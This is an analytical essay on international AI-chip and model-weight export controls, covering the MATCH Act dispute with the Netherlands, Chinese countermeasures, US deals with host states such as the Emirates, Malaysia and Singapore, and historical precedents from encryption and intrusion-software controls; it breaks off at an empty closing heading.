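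The Dutch government has opposed the bill since the spring. *Vragen van het lid Hoogeveen (JA21)* (Hoogeveen and Sjoerdsma, 2026), a set of parliamentary questions and ministerial answers, gives its reasons. The government shares its partners' security concerns, but holds that each country is responsible for its own export controls and that European rules do not single out countries. In June the trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, went to Washington to lobby Congress, which he called an exceptional step (The Star, *The Netherlands lobbies US to drop chip curbs*, 2026).

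By November the EU had joined the dispute. The Straits Times' *EU urges US against move to restrict chip sales* reports that the EU's trade commissioner, Maros Sefcovic, told the United States that controls between allies "must be agreed, not imposed". A French minister said the EU would respond if the law affected companies such as ASML. The Dutch prime minister, Rob Jetten, planned to raise the bill with President Trump at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

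An ally can sometimes lose less by adopting its own controls before Washington acts, provided that it keeps some discretion over which exports to approve. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an American rule would cost the ally 10 in sales and only 1 in Chinese retaliation, because China would blame Washington. If the ally writes its own rule and approves some exports, it loses 6 in sales, but China blames it directly and retaliation costs it 3. Its total loss is 9 instead of 11, so it acts. If its rule has to be as strict as the American one, it loses 10 in sales and 3 from retaliation, so it does better to let the United States impose the rule, and to protest.

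The Dutch decision in 2024 to take over the licensing of two machines fits the view that allies adopt controls when doing so gives them discretion over licensing. A law that accepts only equivalent controls leaves an ally less discretion, so the MATCH Act could make allies less willing to adopt their own controls even as it tightens the restrictions.

### What China did in return

Chinese officials warned allied governments early. CSIS quotes the Chinese ambassador in The Hague as saying, "China won't just swallow this." In July 2023, the month Japan's rules took effect, China announced that exporters of gallium and germanium, two metals used in chips, would need a licence from August. Nordot, a Japanese news service, described this as apparent retaliation for the American restrictions. The requirement covered every destination, so it also affected buyers in Japan and Europe.

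China's later measures fell most directly on the United States. In December 2024, the day after Washington extended its rules, China banned sales of both metals to American buyers. In 2025 it held back rare earth magnets, which are used in motors and weapons. Rogowsky records that in July the United States dropped new licence requirements on chip-design software in response to China's agreement to resume licensing the magnets. Other governments could see that China had obtained a concession from the country with the strictest controls.

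In October 2025, China stopped the Chinese plants of Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker based in the Netherlands, from exporting after the Dutch government took control of decisions at the company. European carmakers warned of shortages. The dispute was about who ran Nexperia, so China was not retaliating for the controls on ASML, but it gave the Dutch a recent example of how a dispute with Beijing could hurt European industry.

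Japan has faced the longest series of Chinese measures. In February 2026 China put 20 Japanese organisations on its export-control list and another 20 on a watch list, and in June it did the same to 40 more, according to Global Times' *China includes 20 Japanese entities on watch list* (2026). In September China required importers of Japanese dichlorosilane, a chipmaking chemical, to pay deposits of up to 99.2 percent.

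The stated reasons for these measures had nothing to do with Japan's chip controls. Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called the listings a response to Japanese remilitarisation, and China described the deposits as an anti-dumping measure. AP traces the tension between the two countries to November 2025, when Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi suggested that Japan's forces could intervene if China attacked Taiwan. The measures also came almost three years after Japan restricted exports of its chipmaking tools. They are therefore better evidence that China can hurt Japan than that it punishes states for export controls.

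### Which motives fit the record?

Fear of China only partly explains how strict each state's controls are. It fits Taiwan, which is among the most threatened states and has strict controls. It fits Japan less well, since Japan worries about China's military far more than the Netherlands does but still lets Tokyo Electron service advanced Chinese factories. It fits the Netherlands badly, because the Dutch government blocked exports of ASML's best machines to China four years before Japan adopted its control list.

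The response to Russia also supports this explanation, since European governments acted faster against the state they feared more. Under much the same laws, they quickly agreed on export controls after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022 but reached no such agreement on China that year. The Center for European Policy Analysis, an American think tank quoted in Freedom Bunker's *America's China Chip Crackdown Pits US Security Hawks Against Dutch Tech Giant* (2026), argues that the MATCH Act needs allies with a shared view of security, while Europe's main security problem is Russia.

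The risk of losing sales better explains why these states limited their controls than why they adopted them. China accounted for about 15 percent of ASML's equipment sales in 2022, before the Dutch restricted any DUV machines. Its share rose to 40 percent in 2024, because Chinese factories were buying heavily and the rules still allowed them to buy many types of machine. The first Dutch controls therefore cost ASML much less than seemed likely when the government announced them.

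Zhang's *Netherlands Seeks To Block US Bill Restricting China's Access To Chipmaking Tools* (2026) reports that China's share of ASML's total net sales fell from 29.1 percent in 2025 to an expected 20 percent or so in 2026. Dutch resistance still grew over the same period, since what matters to ASML is how much of its Chinese business a new rule would forbid. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) estimates that up to $9 billion in sales is at risk. Tokyo Electron gets an even larger share of its revenue from China than ASML does, which gives Japan a strong reason to keep its own rules narrow.

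ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, argues that tighter rules would also speed up China's development of competing machines. He has an obvious interest in saying so, but the broker Bernstein estimates that Chinese toolmakers' share of their home market has already risen from under a tenth in 2021 to over a quarter in 2026. Existing controls may have contributed to that rise, so it does not show how much difference additional ones would make.

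Fear of retaliation is visible mainly in how governments presented their controls. Japan and the Netherlands avoided naming China. Rogowsky writes that Dutch officials grew anxious about the Netherlands being the only EU country openly targeting China and pressed for a European approach. Fear may also have kept the controls narrow, but the wish to protect sales would have had the same effect. China did not retaliate heavily for the 2023 rules, but the reason is unclear. It may have been unwilling to punish the two governments, or it may have seen little need to while their companies kept selling to it.

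American pressure best explains the timing. The Dutch halted the sale of an extreme ultraviolet machine after Secretary of State Mike Pompeo raised it with their prime minister. The 2023 rules came less than a year after the American rules of October 2022, and the Dutch extended theirs in 2024 after the United States claimed authority to control the same machines. Nothing China did in those months explains the dates as well. But the United States also pressed its allies to restrict servicing, without success, so pressure alone did not produce controls that were expensive for the allies.

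### Alignment or hedging?

Those who favour more pressure can argue that it has worked several times and that no major rift followed. Reuters' *Dutch official presses US lawmakers over China chip export bill* reports that the Netherlands joined Pax Silica, the American-led group on AI supply chains, during the June 2026 trip on which Sjoerdsma lobbied against the MATCH Act. They can also argue that gaps remain without pressure. In April 2026 John Moolenaar, chairman of the House committee on China, asked the State Department to press the Dutch over advanced lithography machines that ASML reportedly planned to start shipping to China by the end of the year. In his letter, summarised in House Select Committee on China's *Moolenaar Urges U.S. Engagement with the Netherlands to Close Export Control Loopholes* (2026), he calls these sales a major loophole.

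Another argument is about fairness. American toolmakers gave up servicing work that can bring in up to a quarter of a company's income, while their Dutch and Japanese competitors kept it. An arrangement is unlikely to last if one supplier holds back while the others keep selling.

On the other hand, repeated threats may have taught allies to protect themselves from Washington as well as from Beijing. The Netherlands has turned a bilateral dispute into an EU one, which makes it harder for the United States to pressure the Dutch alone. On 25 November its foreign minister, Tom Berendsen, told reporters during a visit to Beijing that his government was focused on stopping the MATCH Act. But these moves are diplomatic, and the Dutch have kept their existing controls. The evidence of hedging would be stronger if a government loosened its rules or a toolmaker redesigned its machines to avoid American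 parts.

The allies' most persuasive complaint is that American policy is inconsistent. In August 2025 the United States let Nvidia sell its H20 chip to China in return for 15 percent of the proceeds, and it later allowed sales of the more powerful H200 case by case. Bart Groothuis, a Dutch politician, says it makes no sense to block sales of European machines to China while some American companies sell AI chips there. The allies are now in a similar position to supplier B in the earlier example, which had no reason to hold back if it expected A to keep selling.

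Congress may remove part of this objection. The AI Overwatch Act is meant to block sales to China of chips at the level of Nvidia's Blackwell series for at least 18 months, and congressional leaders agreed to put it in the same defence package as the MATCH Act. The H200 is a generation older than Blackwell. Eastland reports that Nvidia has stopped selling its licensed H200s to China, but a company's decision gives allies less assurance than a law would.

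## Why do states that buy or host AI chips accept American conditions or resist them?

Most countries make neither advanced chips nor the machines that produce them. They buy chips for their own use or host data centres that rent computing power to foreign customers. The United States can therefore attach conditions to supply, as Canada did with uranium in the 1970s. In January 2025 Washington offered one set of terms to the whole world, but four months later it abandoned them and began bargaining with countries individually.

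### One offer to everybody

The outgoing Biden administration made the offer in BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. According to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* (2025), the rule extended the licence requirement for advanced AI chips and the weights of some models to every country. It relaxed the chip requirement for governments that Washington trusted.

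The White House fact sheet *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) set out American terms for buying advanced AI chips. Eighteen close allies and partners, among them Japan, the Netherlands and Taiwan, could buy without limit. China, Russia and other states under an American arms embargo could expect to be refused. Each remaining country could import up to about 50,000 advanced chips by the end of 2027. This group covered most of the world, including India, Israel, Poland, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates.

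A government in the middle group could double its cap by signing an arrangement to align its export controls and technology security with American policy. Small orders did not count towards the cap, and companies that passed American security checks could import chips beyond it.

The doubled cap was an inducement whose value depended on how many chips a state wanted. A country that planned to install 30,000 chips gained nothing from it. A country that wanted 80,000 gained 30,000, while one that wanted 500,000 would still have been 400,000 short unless approved companies made up the difference. The offer therefore fell furthest short for the states with the largest plans, whose controls mattered most to the United States.

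The ranking also caused offence. Ten EU members were in the top group and 17, including Poland, were in the middle one, although chips can move freely within the EU. The European Commission objected that the EU was an economic opportunity for the United States, not a security risk. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) records protests from industry and from America's partners and allies.

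On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. The United States formally withdrew it only on 19 November 2026. In *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025), BIS said the rule would have stifled American innovation and damaged relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status. But a new administration has its own reasons to criticise its predecessor's work, and chip companies had lobbied hard against the caps. No cap ever applied to anyone, so the rule can't show how many governments would have signed up for a larger one.

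### A separate deal for the Emirates

The Diffusion Rule gave every state in a group the same terms, like the uniform treaty in Verdier's model. The Trump administration preferred tailored deals, starting in the Gulf. During President Trump's visit in May 2025, the American and Emirati governments announced a very large AI campus in Abu Dhabi, which the Emirati company G42 would build and American companies would help to run. News reports said the governments were discussing up to 500,000 chips a year, five times the doubled cap. The Emirates promised to invest in American data centres and to bring their technology security rules closer to American ones. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised G42 and Humain, a Saudi state-owned company, to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips.

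The United States went further in July 2026, when a new rule removed the Emirates from two lists of countries that raise concerns about missiles and about chemical and biological weapons, and added them to a group of trusted destinations. Until then, according to Arnold & Porter's *Moving up the Country Ladder* (2026), American rules had treated the Emirates as a close security partner in practice but a serious diversion risk on paper. Baker McKenzie (2026) reports that the Commerce Department justified the change by saying that the Emirates were a major defence partner, had supported an American military operation called Epic Fury, had committed themselves to effective export controls, and had close commercial ties with the United States.

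Squire Patton Boggs' *US Extends EAR Enhanced Favourable Treatment to the UAE* (2026) explains that the rule widens exceptions to the licence requirement and that the Commerce Department has to approve each recipient by name, so some news coverage was wrong to describe the change as licence-free trade. Covington's *U.S. Department of Commerce Grants the UAE Additional License Exception Eligibility* (2026) notes that the rule names certain Emirati parties that may receive some advanced computing items without a licence. This arrangement requires less of Emirati customs officers than a national cap would, since US officials can monitor a short list of companies.

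The Emirates got much better terms than the Diffusion Rule had offered them, but their export controls were only one of the four reasons. A state without a military partnership or tens of billions of dollars to invest could copy those controls and still not get the same deal.

### From Pax Silica to San Francisco

Alongside these deals, the State Department built a group called Pax Silica. Japan, Australia, Singapore, South Korea and Israel signed its founding declaration with the United States in December 2025. The department said the group aimed to reduce "coercive dependencies", meaning reliance on suppliers that could use their position to apply pressure, and denied wanting to isolate any country (VOA, 2026).

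India joined Pax Silica in February 2026. By June the group had 20 states and the European Union, according to The National, and 35 countries had signed a separate declaration on the opportunities of AI. Jacob Helberg, the American under secretary of state who runs Pax Silica, said at the June meeting that governments should not approach AI "primarily through the lens of restriction". He also announced Pax Pass, a scheme to speed up customs checks for partners shipping AI goods through Panama. Members could expect some benefits and had given up almost nothing, which helps explain why the group grew so quickly.

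The San Francisco Declaration of 15 November 2026 had fewer signatories. Nine states signed it alongside the United States. Australia, Britain, Japan and South Korea had belonged to the Diffusion Rule's top group, while India, Israel, Qatar, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates had been in the capped group.

In the text, which Tulsa Today reprints, the signatories call protecting "sensitive technologies" and "critical infrastructure" a "shared endeavor". Sensitive technologies are goods, software, materials and knowledge that would give hostile actors a military advantage or undue economic leverage. Critical infrastructure includes ports, energy and communications networks. The signatories also resolve to set up working groups. The proposed topics are policies that favour innovation, the use of AI in key industries, supply chains, security hubs, and the security and resilience of AI itself.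 Export licensing is not among them, although work on the security and resilience of AI could lead to it.

Hindustan Times' *San Francisco Declaration* reports that the signatories agreed to share a list of high-priority technologies. The published text contains no such agreement. It defines sensitive technologies in general terms and lets each government decide which products fit the definition, whether to license them and whom to refuse. It does not name China.

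On 25 November, ten days after the signing, Science and Technology Daily's *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* still described the declaration as the work of the United States and nine partners. This is weak evidence that nobody else had signed by then, not even the three European states Washington had expected to follow within days.

The article, from a Chinese state newspaper, accused the ten of building "an exclusive small circle" and argued that their own companies would lose markets if they excluded China. China's foreign ministry had made a similar complaint before the Trump–Xi meeting. Neither threatened the signatories. China has also been offering cooperation. Singapore signed the American declaration on 15 November. Two days later its prime minister, Lawrence Wong, said that the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) had agreed to China's proposal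 to make 2027 a year of ASEAN–China cooperation on AI, according to CNA's *Singapore prepared to facilitate US checks on how advanced chips are deployed*.

### How Chinese companies use chips abroad

Chinese companies can get American chips through a third country by smuggling or renting them. A smuggler sets up or hires a company in, say, Malaysia. That company buys servers, declares itself the final user and sends them on to China. A Chinese company that rents chips uses them over the internet, and the chips stay in the third country.

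A Chinese company could not legally avoid the controls by buying chips for a foreign subsidiary. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) describes guidance from May 2026 confirming that such subsidiaries have needed a licence since 2023, wherever they operate. But the company could legally rent computing capacity in somebody else's data centre. Business Standard cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, that remote access could supply a quarter of China's AI computing capacity by the end of 2026 and a third a year later.

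American suspicion centred on Megaspeed, a Singapore company with data centres in Malaysia. It bought more than $4.8 billion of Nvidia chips over two years and denies diverting any to China, according to The Tech Portal's *After Nvidia turmoil, US starts policing who can log in* (2026). On 23 November the United States moved to put Megaspeed and six related companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand on its Entity List.

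Nvidia's sales figures for Singapore do not measure smuggling, because buyers can have ordinary reasons for paying through an office there. The Straits Times' *S'pore can facilitate US checks on AI chip use* reports that in 2025 Nvidia attributed 22 percent of its revenue to Singapore, but that only 1 percent of its chips were in use there. Wong explained that most of the chips go straight from the factory to another country. Singapore's customs officers therefore never see most of the chips that its companies buy.

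### The rule of 16 November

The day after the San Francisco signing, the Commerce Department released a rule aimed at both routes. Suppliers now need a licence if they know that a data centre will give Chinese companies access to more than 12 million TPP. That limit is about 1.5 percent of what the Diffusion Rule would have let a capped country import, and it also applies to customers from 21 other states under American arms embargoes.

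A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) explains how the rule addresses obvious ways to get round the limit. Linked data centres count as one, so an operator cannot split a Chinese customer's work between buildings. The limit also covers an intermediary in another country that trains models for a Chinese company. If a data centre operator refuses to say who owns its customers, the supplier must treat that as a warning sign. Systems that only recommend products or posts are exempt.

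Operators that already serve such customers on a large scale have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. The rule's text also includes claims about whether some earlier rental deals were lawful, and Morrison Foerster calls those claims contestable.

The other part of the rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, on the grounds of "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion". Companies with American headquarters are exempt if their suppliers file monthly reports. According to The Straits Times' *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports*, the exemption lets Amazon, Microsoft and Google import chips into Singapore more easily than local companies can.

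The rule also gives governments reasons to cooperate. When deciding on licences, officials will consider how effective a country's export controls are and how well it works with BIS on enforcement (Asianet Newsable, *US Tightens Restrictions On Remote Access To Advanced AI Computing Power*). Countries that tolerate evasion may face import restrictions (Stan, 2026, *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*). These incentives are stronger than any in the San Francisco text.

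Singapore was the only signatory among the five, and signing did not keep it off the list. The State Department organised the declaration, while the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule. They may not have coordinated, or they may never have intended a signature to affect licensing.

### Four hosts

| State | Access to advanced chips | Ties to China | Independence | Capacity to enforce |
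|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Arab Emirates | Exemptions for approved companies; officials presume approval for other licences | Large trade, but G42 says it has given up Chinese hardware | Has money and energy, but relies on American chips and military support | The United States approves recipients by name |
| India | Not among the five listed countries | Military rival with a disputed border | Avoids formal alliances | Belongs to three supplier regimes |
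| Malaysia | Licence needed, except for American companies | Major trading partner and source of data-centre customers | Refuses limits on non-American investors | Lacks a record of who imports the chips |
| Singapore | Licence needed, except for American companies | Major trading partner | Refuses to enforce foreign controls itself | Capable police and customs, but most chips never enter the country |

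India gave up the least, because the declaration asked for no new restrictions and India already had its own reasons to keep sensitive technology from China. India has long objected to rules made by richer countries, so it might have stayed out of a group with binding obligations. Hindustan Times suggests that the real test will be whether partners get better access to chips, minerals and energy.

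Malaysia has the most to lose. It approved 123.5 billion ringgit of data-centre and cloud investment in the first nine months of 2026, more than a third of all the investment it approved, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia talks with US on AI chip curbs, tightens controls*. The bank CIMB estimated that the rule could lower economic growth in 2027 by 0.19 percentage points in its worst case, a six-month disruption with a quarter of current construction postponed. That loss is small compared with the risk of losing American chips altogether, and Malaysia's second finance minister said the country will comply.

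The prime minister, Anwar Ibrahim, was more guarded. He told parliament on 1 December that Malaysia would accept American conditions on American companies but would not stop Chinese or other companies from investing and making chips for their own markets (The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026)). He described the condition as a requirement that chips American companies make in Malaysia go only to the United States. The November rule instead covers the advanced chips that enter Malaysia and who uses them. It does not forbid Chinese investment, so his refusal has few consequences for Malaysia for now, but voters and Beijing can see from it where he would resist further demands.

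Malaysia is also more willing to comply than it is able to. Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* (2026) reports that the government planned to notify 117 approved data-centre projects once Washington had explained the requirements. The trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, later asked the United States for a list of Nvidia's customers. "We do not even know who is importing these chips," he said, according to The Business Times' *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia chip buyer list to enforce curbs*. This supports Stinnett and his colleagues' finding that weak controls often reflect a lack of capacity. A government that preferred not to know could give the same explanation, but Malaysia's request for the names will make it harder for the government to claim ignorance later.

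Singapore has more capable officials and objects more firmly on principle to enforcing other governments' export controls. Wong said this was not Singapore's job, according to The Standard's *Singapore invites US to inspect use of advanced AI chips* (2026), but he offered to help American officials carry out checks, as Singapore had done at Megaspeed in June 2025. A week later he said the two governments were working on a mechanism "where America can do its own enforcement" (The Straits Times' *S'pore working with US on chip export enforcement as Megaspeed probe continues*). This approach lets Singapore keep its legal position while giving Washington much of what it wants.

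Singapore has its own complaints about American cooperation. It began investigating Megaspeed in February 2025 and asked American authorities for help. CNA's *Singapore seeks to ensure 'trusted access' to AI infrastructure under US restrictions* reports that Supermicro, the American company that Singapore believes was involved in the server deals, provided very little information. Wong said that the United States had not provided everything Singapore requested. A host can hardly trace chips through a chain of American sellers if those sellers and their government withhold the records.

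### Does signing make a state a member?

The San Francisco signatories have not joined a supplier regime, since they have no common list to apply through their own laws. Unlike members of the four existing regimes, they have not promised to report refused licences to one another. The declaration is closer to the first meeting of a group that might later write such rules.

Signatories fared better than other states under the November rule. Only one of the nine partners was among the five countries listed, and the other four listed countries were not in Pax Silica in June. But the same selection problem applies here, because the United States invited states that it already trusted or needed. Most of them would probably have stayed off the list without signing anything.

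Hosts' concessions outside the declaration come closer to participation. The Emirates made commitments on export controls, Singapore is helping with inspections, and Malaysia has promised to tell its data centres not to serve the blacklisted companies. All of these are bilateral, and a later government on either side could drop them.

American policy has been unsteady. Within two years Washington announced a cap for Singapore and Malaysia, cancelled it, and then required licences. A government that expects another change has less reason to make concessions to secure the current terms. It may prefer to offer cooperation it can withdraw, such as help with a particular inspection, rather than write American rules into its own law.

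### Could buyers turn to Chinese chips?

A host's bargaining power depends on what it could do without American supply, as was true of nuclear fuel buyers in the 1970s. Even an inferior substitute makes a host harder to pressure, because it would lose less if the United States cut it off.

For now, Chinese chips are a weak substitute for American ones. The best evidence is that Chinese companies, which have the most reason to use domestic chips, still rent American ones abroad. They were trying to reserve more foreign capacity in the days before the rule, according to a Reuters report cited by The Tech Portal. China cannot meet its own demand for advanced chips, so it has few to export. Business Standard reports that most large Chinese technology companies still depend on CUDA, Nvidia's software for programming its chips, so changing suppliers also means rewriting software.

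The United States has tried to make Chinese AI chips risky to use as well as inferior. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips*, BIS warned in May 2025 that using advanced Chinese chips, including Huawei's Ascend series, could break American export controls and lead to fines or imprisonment. The same month, a Malaysian deputy minister announced a national AI project that would run on Huawei chips, but her office withdrew the remarks a day later.

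This could change within a few years. DeepSeek plans to train its next main model, V5, mostly on Huawei's Ascend 950 chips in 2027. Success would show that the chips can handle demanding work, but Huawei would also need to make enough of them to sell abroad. Many hosts mainly want to run finished models for local customers, which is less demanding than training new ones, so Chinese chips could meet their needs before matching Nvidia's best.

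## Could states agree to control exports of model weights?

States have much less experience controlling exports of model weights than exports of chips. The United States wrote the first export control on model weights in January 2025, as Mondaq's *Trump Administration Charts New Path On AI Export Controls* (2025) notes, but never enforced it. China published a draft control of its own in October 2026.

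### The American rule

The control was part of the AI Diffusion Rule. BIS justified it by citing the risk that advanced models would help people without expert training make chemical or biological weapons, and help attackers break into computer systems. It applied only to closed models, whose developers keep the weights private, and only if training had taken at least 10²⁶ operations. Ten thousand H100 chips running at 40 percent of their top speed would take about 290 days to perform that many operations. According to *The Open Weight Paradox*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, the threshold was roughly double the training compute of the most advanced models at the time.

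Sending such weights to most countries required a licence. But BIS's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025) lists an exception that let companies headquartered in the United States or certain allied countries send weights anywhere except to states under an arms embargo. Gibson Dunn's *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access* (2025) adds that these companies had to store the weights in a facility that met security standards. An American company could therefore have run its best model in an Indian data centre that met those standards. For other exports, officials would presume approval if the destination was an ally and refusal otherwise.

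The rule also covered models that foreigners had trained on chips made with American technology. Gibson Dunn concluded that few closed models above the threshold would fall outside it, but doubted that the United States could enforce it abroad, where developers might not hear of the rule or might ignore it.

The American control exempted published weights and closed models less powerful than the best open-weight model, so a developer in any country could narrow its scope by publishing the weights of a more powerful one. *The Open Weight Paradox* argues that the exemptions made the control largely symbolic. That is fair for open models, but the storage standards would have made companies protect closed weights abroad.

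The November 2026 rule, which removed the control, affects models only indirectly. Holland & Knight point out that a supplier may need a licence to send chips to a data centre if a customer there provides models to a Chinese company. The San Francisco Declaration mentions the theft and illicit transfer of software and knowledge, which could include weights, but the text Tulsa Today reprints does not mention weights specifically.

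### China's draft

On 16 October 2026 two Chinese ministries proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to a catalogue of technologies whose export is banned or requires a licence. *技术出口目录修订* (2026), an analysis by the Beijing law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal, explains that exporting a model would require a licence if its training took 10²⁶ operations, if it had two trillion parameters (in effect, weights), or if it ranked among the world's best. The requirement would cover the weights, key copies of them saved during training, source code and training methods.

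The draft also restricts models based on their training data. A model trained on data that China classes as "important" would need an export licence, with some exceptions, and one trained on "core" data could not be exported. Both restrictions would apply even if the data itself stayed in China.

| | American rule, January 2025 | Chinese draft, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 10²⁶ training operations | 10²⁶ operations, two trillion parameters or a top-ten ranking; separate entries for sensitive training data |
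| Published weights | Exempt | Exempt once public; automatic licences for open-source development |
| A country's own companies running models abroad | Exempt outside embargoed states if they met storage standards | Automatic licence possible if they own the data centre |
| Status | Never enforced; removed in November 2026 | Draft; companies must already register exports |

Comments on the draft closed on 15 November, and Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) still described the draft as a proposal five days later. But the duty to register took effect immediately, and it applies to a company that licenses its weights to a foreign user. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) finds no precedent for this in earlier revisions of the catalogue, and suggests the government is collecting information before it decides what to license.

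According to Shivam (2026), in *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem*, the controls would not cover services that foreigners use through a website or an app. A ministry spokesperson quoted in Global Times' *China’s proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety* said that open-source projects could export as soon as they had registered. Because a new model is not public until its developer releases it, the developer would presumably have to register first. That would give officials a chance to delay the release, which they did not have under the American rule.

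The two governments gave similar reasons. The Chinese spokesperson spoke of non-state actors using AI to attack critical infrastructure, much as BIS had. But states that choose the same threshold can still intend to use their controls against each other. ChinaTalk describes the catalogue as a list of technologies that give China leverage over other countries, and the Biden White House said it wanted the world's AI to run "on American rails".

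### One publisher is enough

Export controls on model weights need every capable developer to take part, while controls on chips can work for a while despite a small holdout. If ten countries each made a tenth of the world's advanced chips and nine refused to sell to a target, the target could at first buy no more than a tenth of the supply. But if ten developers had equally good models and nine kept theirs private, the remaining developer could give the target and everyone else a complete copy by publishing its weights.

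Governments would also struggle to stop copies from spreading. The French company Mistral released its Mixtral 8x7B model through BitTorrent, which lets users pass files directly to one another, so there was no central site to shut down. NTIA, the US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, uses this example to explain why developers cannot take back published weights. Weights can also be published without the developer's consent, as happened in March 2023, when somebody posted those of Meta's first LLaMA model online about a week after Meta began sharing them with approved researchers.

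A control on exports of model weights would hurt some developers much more than others. A closed developer already keeps its weights private and sells access over the internet, so it would lose little, while a developer that publishes its weights would lose its main way of attracting users. ChinaTalk writes that Chinese companies gave up revenue by publishing but gained trust, brand recognition and worldwide adoption. In 2026 the Chinese models Kimi K3 from Moonshot, GLM 5.3 from Z.ai and the latest from DeepSeek were among the strongest available for download. In Verdier's terms, China's net loss from joining a control on published weights would be much larger than America's, so it would want a much larger reward for joining.

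American companies would object too. Twenty-five companies and organisations, including Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta, released a letter on 24 July 2026 calling for wider use of open-weight models. More than 270 had signed by 3 August, according to Truthout's *Big Tech’s Debate Over “Open” and “Safe” AI Leaves Corporate Power Unquestioned* (2026). Nvidia has a commercial interest in open-weight models, since customers who run their own models need their own chips.

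Most other states have no frontier developer to restrain, but their companies use downloadable models. Shivam writes that China's draft could make future releases uncertain for Indian businesses. Under a control, such a state would give up something useful and could contribute little. Security officials worry that downloaded models can't be recalled, but such a state may value this, because its government could keep using a model it has downloaded even if Washington or Beijing later cuts off access to other models.

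### How much time a control could buy

A control on closed weights protects only abilities that no open model has, so its value depends on how far open models lag behind closed ones. *Open-weight models*, a page by the research group Epoch AI, describes open models as getting closer to the best closed ones. In October 2025, Epoch put the average lag at about three months on its index of general ability. With that lag, even a control that prevented every leak would keep a new model's abilities from outsiders for only about three months on average.

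That estimate is a year old and predates the strongest models on both sides, so the lag may have grown or shrunk since. Developers can also tune their models to do well on benchmarks, which would make the gap look smaller than it is in practice. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) reports that Chinese start-ups significantly narrowed the gap during the summer of 2026, but gives no figure.

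The average lag hardly matters for some dangerous abilities, because open models already have them. In a report of 29 October 2026, Epoch AI described using the open model GLM 5.3 to attack the Firefox browser. Firefox's developers publish the code of their security fixes before users receive the update. GLM 5.3 turned such fixes into working attacks on six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. Later controls on weights cannot take that ability away from people who have already downloaded the model.

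### Encryption in the 1990s

States have tried before to control software that anyone can copy. In the early 1990s the United States treated strong encryption as a munition, because it could hide messages from American intelligence. In 1991 the programmer Phil Zimmermann gave away PGP, a program for encrypting email, and copies soon appeared abroad. Federal prosecutors investigated him for three years, then dropped the case in January 1996 without charging him. The export rules did not cover printed books, so PGP's supporters printed the source code, took it to Europe and scanned it.

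The United States wanted other countries to adopt similar limits, partly because its companies were losing sales. In December 1998 the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement lifted controls on encryption with keys of up to 56 bits. They also set a 64-bit limit for most mass-market products, which had previously been exempt regardless of key length. Five months earlier the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, had found a 56-bit key in 56 hours with a machine that cost less than $250,000.

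The members kept the exemption for public-domain software, however strong its encryption. Germany, which had agreed to the new limits, then helped fund GnuPG, a free program that did the same job as PGP. In 1999, researchers at George Washington University counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States. In May of that year, a US federal appeals court ruled 2–1 that the US export rules violated the mathematician Daniel Bernstein's right to publish source code. The court later withdrew the decision to rehear the case.

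In January 2000 the United States let companies sell encryption of any strength to most non-government customers after a technical review, and let programmers publish source code if they notified officials. That December, Wassenaar dropped its 64-bit limit on mass-market encryption, which had lasted two years.

Chip controls limit the use of model weights, whereas PGP ran on any home computer. But Wassenaar still has a general exemption for published software and technology. Unless its members changed that exemption too, a new entry for model weights would not cover open weights.

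### Intrusion software after 2013

Around 2011 journalists and activists found that European companies had sold spyware to governments that used it against dissidents. Britain proposed a control, and in December 2013 Wassenaar's members agreed to one. They listed the systems for creating, delivering and operating the spyware, which they called "intrusion software", and the technology for developing it, but not the spyware itself. They exempted common tools such as debuggers.

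The entry on technology alarmed computer security professionals. A researcher who finds a flaw often writes a working attack to prove it, then sends the details to the software's maker. If the maker was in another country, the new wording appeared to treat this as an export that needed a licence. The United States proposed its version in May 2015, and the proposal received more than 260 comments, most of them critical. HP withdrew its sponsorship of a hacking contest in Tokyo that year because of the legal uncertainty.

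The American government shelved its proposal and returned to Wassenaar to renegotiate an entry it had already accepted. In December 2017 the members exempted technology shared to report flaws or respond to attacks, and narrowed the software entries to command-and-control systems. The United States applied the revised control only in March 2022, more than eight years after the original agreement. The EU had applied the first version from the end of 2014, but member governments applied it differently. Italy let the Milan company Hacking Team export to dozens of countries before revoking its licence in 2016.

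Most of the 1990s limits on encryption disappeared, but the control on intrusion software survived in a narrower form. Every bank and online shop wanted strong encryption, whereas intrusion software is a specialised product with few sellers and few legitimate buyers. Open-weight models, which companies use for ordinary work, are more like encryption, while the weights of a few closed models are closer to Hacking Team's product. Researchers would still need exemptions, since they too exchange models across borders to test them.

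### The case for a narrow agreement

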